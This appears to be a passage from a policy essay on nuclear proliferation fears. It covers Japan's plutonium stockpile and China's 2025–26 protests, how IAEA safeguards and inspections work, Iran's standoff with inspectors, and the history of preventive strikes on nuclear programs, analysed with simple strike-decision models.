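The dispute weakens the idea that a protector restrains its ally. Washington had a legal right to stop Tokai but would not risk the alliance by using it. The same pressure continued after the compromise. National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) includes a memorandum in which Richard Holbrooke, one of the three officials, warned that refusing Japan more freedom could "open a fissure" in relations. By contrast, Gerald Oplinger, on Carter's National Security Council staff, warned that the planned reprocessing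 plants would leave a surplus of several hundred tons of plutonium by 2000.

Holbrooke's side won under President Reagan. In 1987 the United States agreed to give Japan advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, so that Japan would no longer have to ask each time. Congress approved the agreement the next year. The agreement's first term ended in 2018, but it remains in force because neither government has terminated it. In July 2018, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission announced that it would reduce the plutonium stock, partly because of pressure from China and the United States, according to a Reuters story that the National Security Archive cites.

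### Four governments and one stockpile

American officials have mostly treated Japan's plutonium as a bad example to other countries and a target for terrorists. According to a 1974 intelligence estimate, Japan was keeping the option of a bomb open and could build one within a few years. But analysts at the CIA and the State Department thought Japan was highly unlikely to do so unless American guarantees collapsed and a serious new threat emerged. Washington could be calm about Japan as long as it trusted its own promise to defend the country, and it could judge that promise better than Beijing could.

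South Korea, like Japan, relies on the United States for protection, and it has complained mainly of unequal treatment. The National Security Archive reports that the South Korean government asks why it cannot reprocess fuel as Japan does. This complaint is easier to make about a neighbour that answers to the same ally, though South Koreans also have bitter memories of Japanese rule.

North Korea has neither Washington's influence over Japan nor South Korea's reason to trust Japan. Its most prominent recent warning was about South Korea. Its state news agency said enrichment there would be a springboard to a "quasi-nuclear weapons state", as Kurlantzick recounts in *Why U.S. Allies in Asia Are Chasing Nuclear Energy*. If planned enrichment in one American ally draws that response, Japan's existing plants presumably worry North Korea as well. But North Korea has its own nuclear weapons, so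 a Japanese bomb would threaten it less than it would threaten a state without them.

Chinese leaders worried about Japan long before it had much plutonium. Before President Nixon's visit to China in 1972, Premier Zhou Enlai told Henry Kissinger that Japan lacked only the warhead and was bound to expand abroad. Nixon assured Zhou that the United States opposed a nuclear-armed Japan, in effect presenting the alliance as protection for China too. But he had privately supported the idea of a Japanese bomb as a counterweight to the communist powers, so his assurance was weaker than it sounded.

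### China's complaints in 2025 and 2026

Beijing's recent protests began with Japanese politics rather than a new plant. Japan's three non-nuclear principles, which date from the late 1960s, are not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them onto Japanese territory. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi angered China by suggesting that Japan might become involved in a conflict over Taiwan. Four days later she declined to confirm that the principles would survive a coming review of security policy. In December a senior security official in her office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons.

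Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was shocked by the official's remark and dismissed the explanation that it was a personal view (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 22, 2025*, 2025). He connected the remark to Takaichi's words about Taiwan and to plutonium stocks far beyond Japan's civilian needs. He also cited the Allied terms of 1945, which barred Japan from keeping industries that would let it re-arm for war. On a strict reading, those terms could rule out reprocessing regardless of what Japan intended to do with the plutonium.

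In April 2026 China took the matter to the NPT review conference in New York, where a Chinese diplomat pledged to "resolutely prevent" Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons, according to Jiji Press's *China Vows to Block Japan's N-Arms Possession at NPT Meeting*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026) claimed that Japan was "only inches away from crossing the nuclear threshold". It asked the conference to demand a timetable for reducing the plutonium surplus. It also called for more intensive IAEA inspections that took account of Japanese leaders' statements, and urged other states to be cautious about nuclear cooperation with Japan.

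The paper puts Japan's separated plutonium at 44.4 tons at the end of 2024, of which 8.6 tons were in Japan. The stock had fallen from about 48 tons in 2017 while China's protests grew louder, so its size can't explain why the protests intensified when they did. The statements by Japanese officials and the quarrel over Taiwan explain the timing much better. Taiwan also gave China a reason to emphasize the nuclear issue as much as possible, so the protests reflect more than fear.

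Japan's Mission to the UN replied that Japan observes the three principles, that its nuclear materials "pose no proliferation concerns", and that it uses most of its plutonium as fuel for power plants. But Japan's plutonium stock fell by under four tons in some eight years, and at that rate it would last about a century. China has a reasonable complaint about the surplus, even if it exaggerates what Japan intends to do with it. The working paper also states that Japan has an operational reprocessing plant, but Tokai has closed and Japan has repeatedly postponed opening Rokkasho.

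Much of China's complaint is about the alliance itself. In the working paper, China objects to closer cooperation on extended deterrence, the use of American nuclear weapons to protect Japan, and to any sharing arrangement that could bring those weapons back to Japan. On 6 August 2026, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, a reporter from Xinhua, China's state news agency, accused Japan in a question to Lin of pursuing nuclear sharing and even a bomb of its own, according to China's Foreign Ministry (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks on August 6, 2026*, 2026). The Soviet Union had objected to the Multilateral Force on much the same grounds. American weapons in Japan might make a Japanese bomb less likely, but they would also put nuclear weapons closer to China.

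The next day Lin welcomed a Japanese poll in which 76 percent of respondents supported keeping the three principles and 77 percent opposed nuclear sharing, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks on August 7, 2026* (2026). The poll is evidence against Japan building a bomb soon, and it fits poorly with the warning that Japan is very close to the nuclear threshold.

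### When the protector's promise weakens

If an alliance keeps q low, doubts about the alliance should raise it. Suppose China thinks Japan has a 2 percent chance of building a bomb with American protection and a 50 percent chance without it. Let r be the chance, in China's view, that Japan will lose that protection. Then

q = 0.02 × (1 − r) + 0.5 × r

When r rises from zero to one half, q rises thirteenfold, from 0.02 to 0.26, even though Japan has built nothing new.

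The rival expects to lose less from a strike as r rises. Suppose China would lose 0.5 of everything at stake if it struck Japan and the United States fought back, and 0.05 if the United States did not. Its expected loss from striking is then c = 0.5 × (1 − r) + 0.05 × r. With s = 0.5 and Δ = 0.3, as in the earlier example of the strike condition, a strike at r = 0.5 would avert an expected loss of 0.039 but cause one of 0.275. At r = 0.9 it would avert 0.068 and cause 0.095. Striking becomes the better choice only when r passes about 0.95. With these invented numbers, as the alliance becomes more doubtful, it stops reassuring China long before it stops deterring an attack.

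Doubts about American protection are now widespread. In *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy*, Sneider quotes Noboru Yamaguchi, a retired general who advises the Japanese government, as saying he no longer believes in any kind of deterrence. Richard Samuels, an American specialist on Japan, told Sneider that the Japanese had never found the American promise completely credible, which is why they keep asking for more assurances. President Trump has also suggested at times that he might not stop allies who want the bomb. If China believes him, it has less reason to expect Washington to restrain Japan, even if it still expects Washington to defend Japan.

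The American promise to defend Japan and West Germany has protected them from attack for decades, but it has reassured Washington about their nuclear programs more reliably than it has reassured their rivals. Moscow grew calmer about West Germany only after NATO dropped the Multilateral Force and Brandt settled the borders, and China has had no comparable settlement with Japan. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Sneider that Japan could assemble a uranium bomb in six months to a year and a plutonium bomb in up to two years. If Japan lost American protection and decided to build a bomb, its rivals would be most afraid during those months and would risk the least by attacking then. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda expects China and Russia to begin with measures short of force, such as cyberattacks, particularly if the United States still offered Japan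 some protection.

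## Inspections and how they calm or alarm

Soviet and Chinese leaders had little reason to trust an American promise about West Germany or Japan. Inspection should be more convincing, because the rival can learn about a state's plants from people who work for neither the state nor its protector. The IAEA says safeguards aim to deter the spread of nuclear weapons through early detection, and inspections that find nothing wrong should lower q, the rival's estimate of the chance of a bomb. Yet The Business Times reported that inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost every day before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants in June 2025.

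### From declaration to conclusion

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics*, a government first declares what nuclear material it has, how much, where it is and what it is for, and the agency then checks these claims independently. The government also submits the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the design with the building, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security. A pipe missing from the design could let an operator remove material unnoticed.

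Under the original Code 3.1, governments could wait to submit a facility's design to the IAEA until 180 days before it first received nuclear material. A modified version requires the design as soon as a government decides to build. Iran stopped applying the modified version in February 2021. According to the IAEA's June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), no other state with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement has stopped applying it.

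The next step is bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors work out

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors count items such as fuel assemblies, measure a sample of them and compare the results with the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. This works well at a power reactor, where the fuel comes in large, numbered pieces, but less well at an enrichment or reprocessing plant, where uranium gas or plutonium solution flows through pipes and every measurement has some error. If Japan's Rokkasho plant ever ran at its planned 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, it would separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. A measurement error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. An error that large could show a worrying shortfall when the operator is honest, or hide a theft when the operator is not.

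To cover the time between visits, inspectors seal containers and install cameras. The IAEA treats both as a complement to its accounting of nuclear material. If the seals are intact and the footage has no gaps, the agency can rely on its last measurement. It calls this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. If the record breaks, the old figures show only what was there at the last inspection, and inspectors have to find and measure everything again.

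Inspectors check seals and accounting records, take samples and wipe surfaces for dust. A few particles can reveal that someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level or handled plutonium. For highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect a loss within about a month. It draws a conclusion about each state once a year, which under an ordinary agreement covers only the material the state has declared.

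### What Iraq and North Korea changed

That limit mattered in Iraq. Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material and found the accounts in order. The accounts left out a secret weapons effort that Iraq ran in buildings the inspectors did not visit, some of them at the same nuclear centre.

In Iraq the IAEA had lacked information, and North Korea had kept inspectors out of two suspected waste sites. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gives inspectors more information and more access. A state that accepts it also reports on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants, usually on a day's notice, and take samples there. The protocol is voluntary, and by the IAEA's count 144 states had one in force in June 2025.

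This wider access lets the agency try to reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. To reach it, the agency must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. This gives much stronger assurance than a clean set of accounts, though it does not prove that nothing is hidden. Accepting the protocol does not guarantee this conclusion. Of the 137 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol in 2024, the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75. For another 61, it could confirm peaceful use only for declared material.

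Refusing the protocol also doesn't mean that a state wants a bomb. Another 45 states had a full agreement and no protocol, and Brazil has long resisted signing one. The broader conclusion doesn't calm every rival. Japan has received it for about two decades, but China still complains about what Japan might do with plutonium that everyone knows it has. The annual conclusion doesn't settle that complaint because it covers only what Japan did the year before.

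### When a warning is worth waiting for

Inspection can make restraint sensible even for a rival that expects the worst, because the rival can wait and strike only if inspectors raise the alarm. Let m be the chance that the rival gets a warning it can use. With the other terms as in the strike condition, its expected losses are

striking now: c + q × (1 − s) × Δ

waiting for a warning: q × [m × (c + (1 − s) × Δ) + (1 − m) × Δ]

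In the earlier example, with q = 0.6, s = 0.5, Δ = 0.3 and c = 0.05, striking has an expected loss of 0.14. With m = 0, waiting has an expected loss of 0.18, so the rival strikes. Waiting becomes the better choice once m exceeds two thirds.

A warning is usable only if inspectors notice a breakout in time, the rival believes them, and the rival can still stop the program. If each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold, m, is about 0.73, and the rival should wait. If one of them drops to 70 percent, m is about 0.57 and the rival should strike. The calculation assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. It also assumes that a later strike would work as well as an early one, which favors waiting because a state that is breaking out can scatter its material first.

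Whether inspectors notice in time depends on how quickly the state could break out. Iran's breakout time under the 2015 deal was one year, so even monthly visits would have left other governments most of a year to respond. If the breakout time were one week, daily visits would leave a few days, barely enough for a government to meet and move aircraft.

A rival may not believe what inspectors report. In early 2003 inspectors told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program in Iraq, but the United States invaded anyway. Argentina and Brazil have had less of this problem because each sends its own inspectors to the other's plants.

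A rival may also believe the inspectors and still strike because it expects the state to expel them later. The Osiraq reactor in Iraq was under IAEA safeguards when Israel bombed it in 1981. Inspectors could vouch for the reactor's use at the time, but they could not guarantee what Saddam Hussein would do once it was running. This is the same commitment problem, which better monitoring does not solve.

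### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The board said that since 2019 Iran had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared sites, where inspectors had found traces of uranium. Israel attacked the next day. The agency stopped its inspections and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its staff for their safety.

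The sequence recurred in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked a day after the agency reported renewed activity near the bombed sites. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* says the 2025 resolution triggered the 12-day war, which is probably too strong, because a campaign against several defended and buried sites can't be planned overnight. The finding may have helped Israel choose the day or justify the decision. Such findings don't usually lead to war. The board's 2006 referral of Iran to the Security Council led to sanctions, and nearly two decades passed before an open attack. By 2025, however, Iran's breakout time was about a week and the country had recently exchanged fire with Israel, so the same kind of finding came at a much more dangerous time.

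For a few months after the 2025 attacks, inspections seemed likely to recover. Iran's president had signed a law in July suspending cooperation with the IAEA, but on 9 September Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, and Abbas Araqchi, Iran's foreign minister, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Grossi told the agency's board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA (2025)). On 20 November the board asked him for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

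In early February 2026 the agency saw in satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. It asked to go in, but Iran refused, having already written that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi was in Geneva advising on indirect talks between the United States and Iran on 26 February, two days before the war began.

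By June the agency had been able to inspect only the Bushehr power station. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and 13 of them were undamaged in the 2025 attacks, so bomb damage cannot fully explain why inspectors were kept out. That month, after Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They did not resume at the bombed sites.

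On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions and Russia, China and Niger opposed (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The four Western sponsors argued that the IAEA's statute had required the referral since the 2025 finding of non-compliance, and that the board had delayed it to give Iran more time (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions (AFP, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

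In his report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. That is different from concluding that Iran had diverted some. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier, and its last figure for the 60 percent uranium, 440.9 kilograms, was partly an estimate, because inspectors had verified only 432.9. It has said it believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board meeting on 19 November.

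Iran's intentions are hard to infer from its exclusion of inspectors. A government that wanted a bomb would keep inspectors away from its uranium, but so might one that had just been bombed and expected more attacks. The effect on m is clearer. Without inspectors, a rival must rely on its own intelligence for warning, and it has more reason to strike on suspicion if it doubts that intelligence. President Trump has claimed that American surveillance is enough. On 4 September he said of Pickaxe, a fortified mountain site near Natanz, "We know everybody that's moving", and added that the United States might hit it very soon.

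### Iran's case against the inspectors

Reza Najafi, Iran's envoy in Vienna, said that Western complaints blaming Iran for the disruption reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also claims that inspection helped the attackers, because the board's findings gave them legal cover and inspectors' information could guide bombs. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, argues that Washington has access to that information and that nothing guarantees it won't be used to pick new targets. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a Savage Minds blog post, relays a more serious Iranian charge, that Grossi himself passed on sensitive information, but gives no evidence for it.

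The attackers already knew where Natanz and Fordow were, because both sites had been public knowledge for years. But IAEA inspectors learn things that satellites can't show, such as which hall holds which machines and where operators store the enriched uranium. The agency reports some of this to its member states, including the United States.

Iran's worry therefore makes sense even if nobody leaked anything. With Δ = 0.3 and c = 0.05, a strike is tempting when q × s is greater than about 0.167. If q is 0.3 and s is 0.5, the product is 0.15 and the rival holds back. If inspections lower q to 0.25 but raise s to 0.75 by showing the rival what to hit, the product rises to 0.19 and the rival is tempted to strike. If they had cut q to 0.1, with s still at 0.75, the product would be 0.075, well below 0.167. Inspections endanger the inspected state when they reveal a lot about its plants but do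 little to change a rival's view of its intentions, and Israel's view was probably hard to change.

Other parts of Iran's case are weaker. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, and that all Iranian nuclear facilities had been under its supervision (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). But on the day Israel attacked, Grossi said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked and cited IAEA resolutions under which armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter. Eslami's claim about supervision leaves out the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors have never entered, and the undeclared sites that led to the 2025 finding.

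The United States has made Iran's suspicion easier to defend. The State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his agency would try to protect confidential information. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran still affirms a "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once conditions allow, but says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens new attacks.

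Grossi has proposed gradual steps. In February the agency had already offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at Iran's atomic energy headquarters in Tehran, so that inspectors would not have to go near the site. Iran says the plant was attacked in 2025 but has not given the agency the plant's exact location, which an air force would also need to bomb it again.

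## Attacks on nuclear programs and what triggered them

By Fuhrmann's count, governments attacked nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times between 1941 and 2012. The table lists the main cases since the 1960s, including attacks that leaders prepared or seriously considered but never carried out.

| Attacker | Target | Year | State of the program | Immediate trigger | Outcome |
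|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 1963–64 | Close to a first test | The expected test | Plan dropped; China tested in October 1964 |
| Egypt | Dimona, Israel | 1967 | Reactor running | Crisis before the Six-Day War | Plan overtaken when Israel attacked first |
| Soviet Union | Y Plant, South Africa | 1970s | Enrichment under way | Apparent preparations for a test | Washington declined to help; South Africa later built six bombs |
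| Iran | Osiraq, Iraq | 1980 | Reactor unfinished | Iraq's invasion of Iran | Minor damage |
| Israel | Osiraq, Iraq | 1981 | Reactor nearly ready to run | Approaching start-up | Reactor destroyed; secret weapons program followed |
| India | Kahuta, Pakistan | 1982–87 | Enrichment plant | Progress at Kahuta; military crises | Plans dropped; Pakistan built the bomb |
| Iraq | Bushehr, Iran | 1984–88 | Power plant under construction | Bombing campaign against Iran's economy | Repeated damage; Russia later finished the plant |
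| United States and allies | Iraq | 1991 | Secret enrichment and a crash bomb program | War over Kuwait | Some plants destroyed, others missed |
| United States | Yongbyon, North Korea | 1994 | Fuel ready for reprocessing | Unloading of the reactor | Plan dropped for a deal; first bomb test in 2006 |
| Israel | Al-Kibar, Syria | 2007 | Secret reactor, not yet running | Discovery of the reactor | Reactor destroyed; no known replacement |
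| Israel, then United States | Iran | 2025 | Breakout time of about a week | Stalled talks; Israeli claims of weapons work | Enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged; uranium unverified |
| United States and Israel | Iran | 2026 | Enrichment apparently stopped | Failed talks; Iran's missile buildup | Sites hit again; conflict unresolved in November |

Several of these attacks were side effects of wars that began for other reasons. Iranian jets hit Osiraq on their way home from another raid, days after Iraq invaded Iran. Peacetime attacks are better evidence of what makes a government act on its fear. In two of them, on Osiraq in 1981 and al-Kibar in 2007, Israel wanted to bomb the reactor before it started up.

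### Osiraq and Syria

France agreed in the mid-1970s to sell Iraq a research reactor fuelled with uranium enriched to 93 percent. Israel feared that Iraq would build a bomb from the fuel or from plutonium made in the reactor. It apparently tried sabotage first. In April 1979 an explosion at a French port damaged reactor parts awaiting shipment, and in June 1980 an Egyptian physicist working for the Iraqi program was murdered in Paris. Most accounts blame Israeli agents for both.

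Prime Minister Menachem Begin's cabinet approved an air raid in principle in October 1980. The head of the Mossad, the head of military intelligence and the deputy prime minister all opposed it. They had seen the same intelligence as Begin, so they disagreed with him about how soon Iraq could build a bomb and how much the raid would harm Israel's relations abroad.

After the raid, the Israeli government said it had attacked when it did because the reactor would start up in July or September 1981. It said no Israeli government could bomb the reactor after that, because doing so would spread lethal radioactivity over Baghdad. Begin also faced an election on 30 June. His opponent, Shimon Peres, had written to him in May urging him not to attack, and Begin doubted that a Peres government would ever order the raid. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and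 a French civilian.

Both deadlines concerned Israel's ability to attack. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq was not about to build a weapon. The Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. The United States voted in favour and delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel.

Israel faced a similar deadline in 2007, after its intelligence services obtained photographs of a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help near the Euphrates. Bombing the reactor once it was running could have contaminated the river. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons program, partly because they had found no reprocessing plant. After President Bush declined to bomb the reactor, Israel destroyed it in September and said nothing in public. Israel's silence let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, avoid both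 retaliating and admitting what he had lost. Syria then bulldozed the site, and few leaders criticized Israel.

### Why the United States held back at Yongbyon

The United States had more reason to fear North Korea's program in 1994 than Israel had to fear Iraq's in 1981. The reactor fuel North Korea unloaded that spring contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, and a plant that could separate the plutonium was nearby. American intelligence thought the country might already have enough for one or two. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

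Perry's staff prepared a plan to destroy the Yongbyon plants with precision bombs, and he was confident that it would work without releasing much radiation. But he expected North Korea to respond by attacking the South, and Seoul was within range of its artillery. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, American commanders estimated that the first ninety days of a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties, not counting civilians. The raid also would not have destroyed any plutonium that North Korea had already separated and hidden.

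South Korea, the ally that would have suffered most, opposed an American strike on Yongbyon. It had considered its own raid there as early as 1991, but President Kim Young-sam later said that he had told President Clinton in 1994 that he would not send a single soldier to such a war. Clinton therefore chose to seek sanctions and prepare to reinforce the American troops in Korea. This was also dangerous, because North Korea had said that it would treat sanctions as an act of war.

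On 16 June Clinton's advisers were discussing the reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang. He had met Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, who was willing to freeze the program. That October North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. Washington still feared the program, but the freeze gave it an alternative to both war and a North Korean arsenal. Without Carter's call, the reinforcements alone might have led to a war that neither government had chosen.

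### Iran in June 2025

When Netanyahu announced Israel's attack on 13 June 2025, he claimed that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn it into weapons (Netanyahu, *Operation Rising Lion*, 2025). He said that Iran could have a bomb "in a very short time" if nobody stopped it (Israel Hayom, *Netanyahu's historic words*, 2025). The uranium claim matched published IAEA figures, but the claim about weapons work was new, and Israel published little evidence for it.

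The claim was also hard to reconcile with Gabbard's assessment in March, and during the attack Grossi said the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. A country can do scattered research useful for a bomb without having decided to build one, and Israel may have had intelligence that others lacked. So the public record doesn't prove Netanyahu wrong, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe the danger had suddenly grown in the weeks before the attack.

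The United States joined Israel's attack on Iran on 22 June. In US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the acting ambassador, Dorothy Shea, gave reasons that did not depend on the Israeli claim. She wrote that the American action was directed solely against the nuclear program and aimed to destroy Iran's "nuclear enrichment capacity". Iran, she argued, had refused to stop enriching uranium beyond what power stations need. She did not claim that it had started to build a bomb, but wrote that its record of violence made it "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that it would never use one.

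Washington could have made much the same argument a year earlier, so it doesn't explain why the attack came in June. By then, Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences in raids in October 2024 and had weakened Hezbollah, which Iran relied on to retaliate. The fall of Assad in December had opened Syrian airspace to Israeli aircraft. Trump had also given Iran sixty days to reach an agreement, and he pointed out that Israel attacked on the sixty-first. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet again that weekend.

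### The war that began on 28 February 2026

The reasons for the second war were broader. Trump said the strikes would destroy Iran's missiles and annihilate its navy (Ward, *Trump says US carrying out major combat operations in Iran*, 2026), and he urged Iranians to "take over your government" (Associated Press, *Trump urges Iranians to 'take over your government'*, 2026). He also said Iran had "rejected every opportunity to renounce their nuclear ambitions" (Associated Press, *Trump says the U.S. has begun 'major combat operations in Iran'*, 2026).

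The White House (2026) told Congress on 2 March that Iran was still seeking the means to possess nuclear weapons, but its list of targets included no nuclear sites, only missile sites, naval mining equipment, air defences and command posts. Strikes also hit nuclear sites. Iran's foreign minister complained of two strikes on Natanz on 1 March and another 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran writes to UN Security Council over strikes on nuclear sites* (2026).

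The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) links the missiles to the nuclear program most clearly. In it, Ambassador Michael Waltz wrote that Iran had greatly expanded missile production to overwhelm its neighbours' air defences and so "provide a shield" for rebuilding its nuclear program. Netanyahu gave a second reason for haste, saying that Iran had meant to bury its missile and nuclear production too deep under a mountain for American B-2 bombers to reach, according to the advocacy site United with Israel.

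In the strike condition, more missiles would raise c and a deeper site would lower s. Both are reasons to attack before a program recovers, even if it is at its weakest in years, as public intelligence suggests Iran's was. In remarks published in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2026), Gabbard wrote that the entrances to the bombed underground plants had been closed with cement. She added that her agencies were still watching for signs of whether Iran's leaders would authorize a weapons program. Trump had warned of Iranian missiles that could reach the United States, but she wrote only that Iran could begin to develop a usable one before 2035 if it chose to.

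However, the IAEA could see less than American intelligence claimed to. The day before the war, it reported in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) that it could not determine the purpose of activity at Natanz and Fordow without access. A government that expected the worst could read that activity as repair work. According to the same report, American-Iranian negotiations were continuing, with technical talks due in Vienna the following week. DAWN (2026), an advocacy group that considers the war illegal, notes that the Omani mediator had spoken of a breakthrough the day before the strikes, but Waltz wrote that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. Outsiders cannot settle that disagreement, but Washington attacked before the scheduled talks took place.

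The other stated aims also make the nuclear program a poor explanation for the whole war. One was to destroy Iran's navy, which would not stop enrichment. Iran's government had just killed thousands of protesters, by Gabbard's account, and Trump's appeal to the public suggests that he saw a chance to bring the government down. Since then, though, he has stressed preventing an Iranian bomb more than any other aim, according to The Business Times.

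### From fear to action

Past fighting and autocratic rule help predict which programs rivals consider attacking, but they don't explain why India spared Kahuta or why Israel waited until 2025 to bomb Iran. Those decisions depended on whether an attack was possible, what harm it would bring the attacker and whether it could wait.

Whether an attack can succeed depends partly on how many sites there are and how well they are protected. Iraq's and Syria's programs each depended on a single reactor. In Iran, by contrast, Fuhrmann listed six facilities in 2012 that an attacker would probably have to destroy. Some states that felt threatened had no means of attacking at all. Zambia, for example, may have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s, but it could not have destroyed the plants. Israel had aircraft that could reach Fordow but no bomb heavy enough to destroy it, so that part of the 2025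 campaign depended on American B-2s.

Attackers also depend on other governments in less technical ways. President Kennedy sounded out Moscow in July 1963 about action against China's program, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. The Soviet Union later approached Washington about South Africa's program and was also turned down. A refusal doesn't always stop an attack, and Israel went ahead in Syria despite one. It matters more when the refusing ally's territory would be the battlefield, as in Korea.

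India had reason to fear retaliation. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Kahuta and called it off at the last minute, and her son Rajiv considered one again in 1986–87. Pakistani officials had meanwhile looked at attacking Indian nuclear sites, so a raid could easily have led to an exchange that damaged both programs. Although the two governments remained enemies and each still feared the other's bomb, they agreed in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

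A closing window can make a government attack even when its fear has not changed. Suppose a rival puts q at 0.5, and that s = 0.9, Δ = 0.3 and c = 0.05. If it strikes now, its expected loss is

0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.065

Now suppose the rival could wait a year and learn for certain whether the program was aimed at a bomb. If a strike would work as well then as now, the rival would attack only if the program was aimed at a bomb. Its expected loss from waiting would be 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.04, so waiting is better. But if the plants will be deep underground by then, with s down to 0.1, a late strike wouldn't be worthwhile. The rival would have to accept a bomb if the program was aimed at one, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so it strikes now, even though its fear of a bomb is the same in both cases.

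This helps explain why burying a plant is risky for its owner. A deeper site protects the program once it is finished, but the digging gives a rival a reason to attack before then.

The last factor is the leader's beliefs. Rachel Whitlark argues in *All Options on the Table* (2021) that leaders take office with settled beliefs about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and whether a particular enemy can be deterred. Leaders who think the danger is high and doubt that the enemy can be deterred consider preventive attack, while others facing the same program don't.

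Her comparison of Kennedy and Johnson is the most useful because the Chinese program hardly changed from one presidency to the next. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be a disaster, and his officials considered options including Taiwanese saboteurs and even tactical nuclear weapons. Johnson was less alarmed. In September 1964 his advisers agreed not to make an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb a month later.

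But Johnson also knew that Moscow had already shown no interest, and he was running for election as the candidate less likely to start a war. Kennedy was alarmed but never ordered an attack. Leaders' beliefs therefore seem to explain who asks for plans better than who carries them out. Whitlark's best case is probably Begin in 1981, because he overrode his own intelligence chiefs. Trump's decision to attack Iran after earlier presidents had held back may be another, although by 2025 Iran had far more enriched uranium and weaker defences than when they were in office.

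### What the strikes achieved

For years many people cited Israel's raid on Osiraq as proof that a preventive strike can work. Iraq never replaced the reactor, and it had no bomb when it went to war with the United States ten years later. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli air force commander who had planned the raid, saying it had made his job easier.

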